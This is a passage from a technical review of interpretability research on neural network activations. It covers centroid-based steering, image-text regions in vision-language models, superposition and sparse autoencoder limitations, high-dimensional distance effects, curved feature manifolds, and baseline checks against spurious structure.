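Steering moves an activation x toward the cluster centroid μ_k by adding α(μ_k − x), so the added vector depends on x. With α = 1, the centroid replaces the activation completely. Adding the centroid as an ordinary steering vector instead reduced the average score in Gemma's layer 18 from 0.24 to 0.12.

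These scores are computed as in AxBench. A language model gave each continuation of "I think that" two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the intended concept and one for fluency, and the final score is their harmonic mean. Shafran and colleagues tried 15 strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE directions and kept the best. In Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly twice that for SAE directions. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although centroids did worse in layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores.

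The absolute scores were low, however. In the test where centroids scored 0.24 out of a possible 2, SAE directions scored 0.195. Centroids also made the text somewhat less fluent, with ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAE directions. Each method steered towards its own concepts, so part of the difference may be that broad themes are easier to produce than narrow ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that trains one direction per concept.

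In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that location matters. They studied six concepts with many members, such as animals and countries, in four models. They steered the models with random points from each method's representation of a concept, then checked whether the generated text stayed on the concept and covered its full range. Subspaces that passed through the mean of the concept's activations steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of this advantage came from the mean rather than the choice of directions around it. No method consistently beat prompting either.

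Clusters can also help choose a steering direction based on where an activation starts. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes a method that clusters the activations with and without a concept separately, then matches the two sets of clusters. For example, if one set has equally large clusters at 0 and 10 on a line and the other has them at 1 and 13, the difference of means would move every activation by 2. Matching the clusters in order moves the cluster at 0 by 1 and the cluster at 10 by 3, so both centroids land on their targets. With only one cluster in each set, the method is the same as the difference of means. *IDEEA* (2026) similarly chooses a direction while the model is running, using that of the cluster nearest to the current activation.

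How well the groups separate may help predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation strongly predicted whether steering worked across several model families. It tested only mean-difference steering and did not establish whether separation causes steering to work.

### Images and text in the same region

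Models that accept images and text process both in the same residual stream, so an MFA can show where the two share a region. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) fitted 8,192 regions to each of three layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They called a region mixed if image patches and text tokens each made up less than 80% of its activations.

In LLaVA, the number of regions that mixed images and text rose with depth, from 0 to 55 to 472. In Qwen3-VL, it fell from 464 to 61, then rose to 128. Qwen3-VL adds visual information at several early layers, which may explain the early mixing. One mixed region contained pictures of polar bears and the words for them. Still, most regions in every layer were dominated by one kind of input, and at most about 6% were mixed.

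Steering towards centroids also worked across images and text. In LLaVA's layer 8, Kachko and colleagues moved the activations of image patches towards the centroids of regions dominated by images. The median score was 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an SAE and 0.09 for the difference of means. Moving image activations towards the centroids of text regions worked almost as well, at 1.24. The difference of means came from sentences about each concept, so it was a weak baseline for steering image patches. Steering was less reliable in late layers.

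People rated 80 of the outputs. The median score was 1.64 for centroids and 1.43 for prompting, while the other two methods scored about 0.3. Prompting scored slightly higher than centroids in LLaVA and much lower in Qwen3-VL.

Kachko and colleagues also used the regions as coordinates, describing each activation by its region probabilities and its positions within the regions. They then tried to match photographs to pictures of written class names, with 1,000 classes to choose from. In Qwen3-VL's layer 27, the correct match ranked first 48.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% when they compared the raw activations. In LLaVA, accuracy stayed below 5%.

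## What breaks when the readout is applied to deep and wide networks?

A single cluster label describes an input well if only one property of the input matters, as with a handwritten digit. A word in running text has many properties, such as its language, topic and part of speech. If each combination of properties needs its own cluster, ten colours and ten languages require 100 clusters. Twenty independent yes-or-no features require 2^20 = 1,048,576 clusters, though only 20 directions can represent them. A sample of a million activations would average less than one per cluster.

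Using fewer clusters loses information. A label chosen from k clusters carries at most log₂ k bits, so 2,048 clusters give at most 11 bits about an activation, while 20 independent features that are each active half the time carry 20. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence about blue boats, which should lie close both to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about boats. Hard clustering puts it in one group and loses its connection to the other. Mixtures of factor analysers recover some of the lost information because they also record where an activation lies within its region.

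### More features than units

The number of combinations is larger still if language models use superposition to store more features than a layer has units. For a layer with n units, the superposition hypothesis is that an activation x has the form

x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m,

where the f's are feature directions, m is larger than n, and nearly all the strengths a_j are zero for any one input. At most n directions can all be at right angles in n dimensions, so some of these must overlap.

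In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to pass 10,000 features through two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time. With enough training data, the network stored five of the features as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon and largely left out the rest.

If five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is active with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU removes all the false readings. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active with strength 1, the activation is the same as if only the feature between them were active, with strength 0.62.

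Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Wide layers have much more room for nearly orthogonal directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so each active feature adds very little error to the readout of any other.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs do this on synthetic data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered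 43%. Almost all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

This test used 20 directions at a time in 100 dimensions, a larger share than in the same researchers' SAEs for a real model, Gemma-2-2B, which used 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions. But the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

When Henighan and colleagues trained their network on little data, its feature directions formed a messy scatter, while the hidden activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. A tidy arrangement of training activations can thus reflect memorized examples instead of general features. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment, found that such networks switched to general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data.

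### Nearly equal distances

As the number of dimensions grows, distances between random points vary less relative to their size, which is a problem regardless of which features the distances reflect. Suppose two random points have d independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The squared difference in one coordinate has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so its mean is 2d and its standard deviation is √(8d). The distance itself is therefore about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the value of d.

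The typical distance between points grows with the number of dimensions, but the variation around it does not. Distances vary by about 22% of their mean in 10 dimensions, 2.2% in 1,000, and 0.7% in 10,000. Small differences in distance then determine which points a clustering method merges, as they did in Bullinaria's network. Tao gave up clustering larger networks for much the same reason.

The calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent. If all the points lie on a flat ten-dimensional sheet inside a 10,000-dimensional space, their distances vary by 22%, because the extra dimensions add nothing. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) also notes that distances become equal more slowly when the dimensions depend on one another. Classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest training points still work reasonably well on high-dimensional data. *Breaking the curse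 of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests this may be because the data have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data.

TwoNN, a common method for estimating intrinsic dimension, compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/k) times as far away as the first, which is 41% farther in two dimensions but only 3.5% farther in twenty. The method estimates k from this ratio. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak estimates of about 19 to 22 for six language models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. For models with more than 3,500 dimensions, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports estimates far below the number of units.

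These estimates are probably not the true dimensions. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that a layer cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of its input if there is a limit on how much it can stretch distances. Almost every standard layer has such a limit. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of both image classifiers and language models, so even their pattern across layers must be wrong. The usual estimators also greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high.

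The estimates are still useful evidence about distances, because they are calculated from distances between neighbours. An estimate of 20 means that a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than its nearest, whatever the true dimension is. For an estimate of 2,000, the difference would be 0.03%. So distances in language models are much less uniform than the number of units would suggest, although 3.5% is still a small difference.

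Distances can rank neighbours correctly even when they are nearly equal. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) models each observed point as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each with normal noise of variance 1. Points A and B have the same true position, and C's true position is 31.6 away. The observed distance from A is about 141 to B and 145 to C, a difference of only 2.5%. By the paper's formula, B still appears closer to A than C does 99.7% of the time, because the noise largely averages out over so many coordinates. If C's true position is only 10 away, the figure falls to 61%.

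A network's activations have no measurement noise, but features other than the target have a similar effect. They usually affect many units together, so they average out less well than independent noise. Low intrinsic dimension makes distances vary more, but the variation may come from these other features.

### Features that lie on a curve

Some features are neither clusters nor straight directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the line width, and work out whether the next word fits.

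A linear probe can be accurate even when a model stores a quantity along a curve, just as height can be read along a straight axis from points on a rising spiral. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layers predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages.

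On a curve, the model can keep 150 positions well separated while the activations stay about equally long. On a line, it would need either very long activations for high counts or very small steps between neighbouring counts.

A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. Suppose the model stores the character count as an angle α on a circle and the line width as an angle β. The dot product of the two points is cos(α − β), which is largest when the angles match. A slight rotation of one circle moves the peak to where the count is just below the width. On a straight line, the product of the two numbers would keep growing. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the model's curves this way, each by a different offset, so that together they estimate how many characters remain.

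Two experiments confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for that count with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

Such a curve has no gaps, so k-means would cut it into as many pieces as the user asked for. A dictionary of sparse features also divides the curve. Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary had ten features for character count, including one active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The features helped the researchers discover the curve. They had previously made little progress with probes, which they had trained to predict quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

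Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined this fragmentation in Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found curves and curved surfaces for concepts such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. If a curve lies in a three-dimensional subspace, an SAE could in principle describe it with three directions that are active together. In practice, five types of SAE spread each curve over many more directions, some of them redundant, which they call "dilution". On the curve for years, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example from the same work, in which one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat cover opposite ends of the temperature curve.

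Grouping the fragments by direction didn't work because pieces of the same curve can point in quite different ways. Grouping them by when they are active worked better in a small test with three features from each of three curves. When applied to a full SAE, this method recovered known curves and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it an unreliable workaround because many features respond to a mixture of things.

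Centroids can be useful as markers along a curve. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the "Wednesday" centroid to the "Thursday" centroid, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This suggests that the days are better described as positions on one structure than as seven separate clusters.

### Meaningful neighbourhoods without accurate storage

A network can store a feature poorly even when the feature's neighbours are sensible. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a list of the words in a passage and then reconstruct it. The hidden layer had far fewer units than the 10,000 words in the vocabulary, so each word became a direction in a crowded space. The clusters in this experiment are groups of word directions rather than groups of inputs.

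With 200 hidden units, words for sport, science and other topics formed clusters, and the science words divided further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, were near related words. The network had learned which words tend to occur together, even with too few units to store each word separately.

The network reconstructed many words partly from other words that usually appear with them. When the input contained only "Christmas", the output for that word was 0.2 instead of 1. Adding words such as "December" brought it closer to 1. The output for "Beatles" was near zero when the word appeared alone, yet its R² on ordinary passages was above 0.5. Overlap between directions is therefore not always harmful, although it is in the pentagon, but it means that a word's neighbourhood may mostly reflect the data.

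The twelve months formed a circle in the same network. Principal component analysis of the raw word lists also gives a circle, because passages that mention January mention February more often than August. Other networks build structures that the input statistics don't contain. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the compass direction between pairs of American cities, and its activations formed a map. Keeping only the activation directions for the two map coordinates reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. Such an intervention shows that a shape matters to the task, which can't be concluded from the shape alone.

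### Distortions in flat maps

Most of the evidence for Prieto and colleagues' word clusters comes from UMAP maps. Like t-SNE, UMAP places points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, and gives much less weight to longer distances. The sizes of groups and the gaps between them can therefore be misleading. Users can also change how tightly groups are packed, and Prieto and colleagues set UMAP's minimum distance to 0.01, which lets it put neighbours almost on top of one another.

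Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat map. In a fully collapsed classifier with ten classes, the class centroids are all equally far apart. A plane can hold at most three equidistant points, so every flat map of the ten centroids will make some classes look more closely related than others. Similarly, if a map puts boats and blue things far apart, it can't place the sentence about blue boats next to both.

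A map also can't recover neighbours once noise has made them random. In Vandaele and colleagues' synthetic tests, common dimension-reduction methods started to fail at the noise threshold where neighbours became random. Reducing the dimension can help when the signal is strong enough. In gene-activity data with 1,770 dimensions, projecting cells onto two principal components removed many false links between separate branches of cell development. These results are a reason to check an apparent neighbourhood in the original space as well as on the map.

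### The most prominent feature

Methods that don't use labels tend to find whatever varies most, even if the researcher is looking for something else. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with k-means, PCA and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for what a language model represents as true. CCS gives the model two versions of each question, one with each possible answer, and trains a probe so that its probabilities for the two versions add up to 1 and neither is close to 0.5.

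Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that mention bananas and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives h for the first version and 1 − h for the second is perfectly consistent and confident, so CCS does not favor a truth probe over this one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested k-means, PCA and CCS on film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, all three separated positive reviews from negative ones well. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while k-means and PCA accurately separated "Banana" from "Shed". They ran CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of the runs also separated the prompts by the added word rather than by the review.

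A more realistic version included the opinion of "Alice", supposedly an expert, on whether the review was positive or negative. All three methods then found Alice's opinion. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

Within the groups for Alice's opinion, the activations still formed smaller subgroups according to the sentiment of the reviews. Nothing in the methods specified which grouping the researchers wanted. Finer clusters or later principal components might recover the sentiment, but someone would need at least a few labelled reviews to recognise it.

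### A class signal that does not cluster

Class information can also be present when members of the same class are not close together. In the XOR problem, the two nearest neighbours of every input belong to the opposite class, but a network with two hidden units can classify all four inputs. In *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) found something similar in networks that each store one image.

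These small networks, called implicit neural representations, take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour. Each network's weights encode an image, and a second network, the reader, classifies the image from those weights. Each point is now a set of weights rather than activations, but one can look for clusters in the same way. Clusters are more likely to form in this setting because all the small networks start from the same weights and the classification loss influences how they are fitted.

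If the reader relied on clusters, moving weights for the same class closer together should improve its accuracy. Guo and colleagues added pressure to do this during training. Averaged over 12 configurations without the pressure and 4 with it, the rate at which nearest neighbours shared a class rose from 23.75% to 25.70%, but the reader's accuracy fell from 61.65% to 59.24%. The increase in neighbour agreement is less certain than the drop in accuracy, because agreement barely changed in a smaller comparison repeated with different random seeds. Across three combinations of dataset and network size, a version of the pressure lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

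Clusters did appear later, inside the reader. Agreement between neighbours rose from around 25% at the reader's input to more than 50% in its late layers, where this agreement also tracked accuracy. A cluster readout can therefore fail at one layer and work several layers later, after the network has recombined the information.

Guo and colleagues also found part of how the class information reaches the output. When they set the small networks' bias values to a neutral value just before the reader received them, accuracy fell by 13.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a weight with matching variance changed accuracy by less than one point. The experiments cover one type of image network, so they don't show how often class information takes this form elsewhere.

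### Checks against false structure

The simplest check is to apply the same readout to an untrained network, a comparison that Elman's word tree lacked. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and had another language model describe the resulting features. They scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature.

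The scores for trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, but the gap was larger in small models. A random network still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so an SAE can find features for individual words even though the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence a new random vector, the scores dropped to near chance.

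Features from trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activated them. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. An untrained baseline is therefore most informative when training should change what is being measured. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

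Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. In some versions they fixed its directions or its encoder at random values, and in another they let each direction move only as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known concepts from single features. The 0.8 limit still leaves room for learning, because a direction that meets it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

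Shuffled labels, like Bullinaria's random groups of words, test whether a readout could have separated any groups, even arbitrary ones. There is a 1 in 20 probability that the true labels would, by chance alone, give a better result on new inputs than all of 19 shuffled versions. Shuffling can also test whether the network uses a value. When Guo and colleagues exchanged the bias values between images, the reader's accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a matched control, so the reader depended on each image's own bias values. Shuffled labels would not have exposed the problem with "Banana" and "Shed", because those groups were real.

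Repeat runs show how much a result depends on chance. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, almost half of the CCS probes learned that opinion on the affected questions. If a method gives each of two answers half the time, three runs will agree a quarter of the time, so a few repeats may not be enough. Even when runs agree, the method may not have found the right feature. Disagreement can also be harmless. Bhalla and colleagues point out that two SAEs may divide the same curve at different places, so it is better to compare the subspaces that groups of features span than to match single directions.

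Interventions provide more direct evidence, but researchers also have to make the same edit with arbitrary directions to show that the learned ones are better. When Korznikov and colleagues edited entity attributes with the RAVEL benchmark, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.
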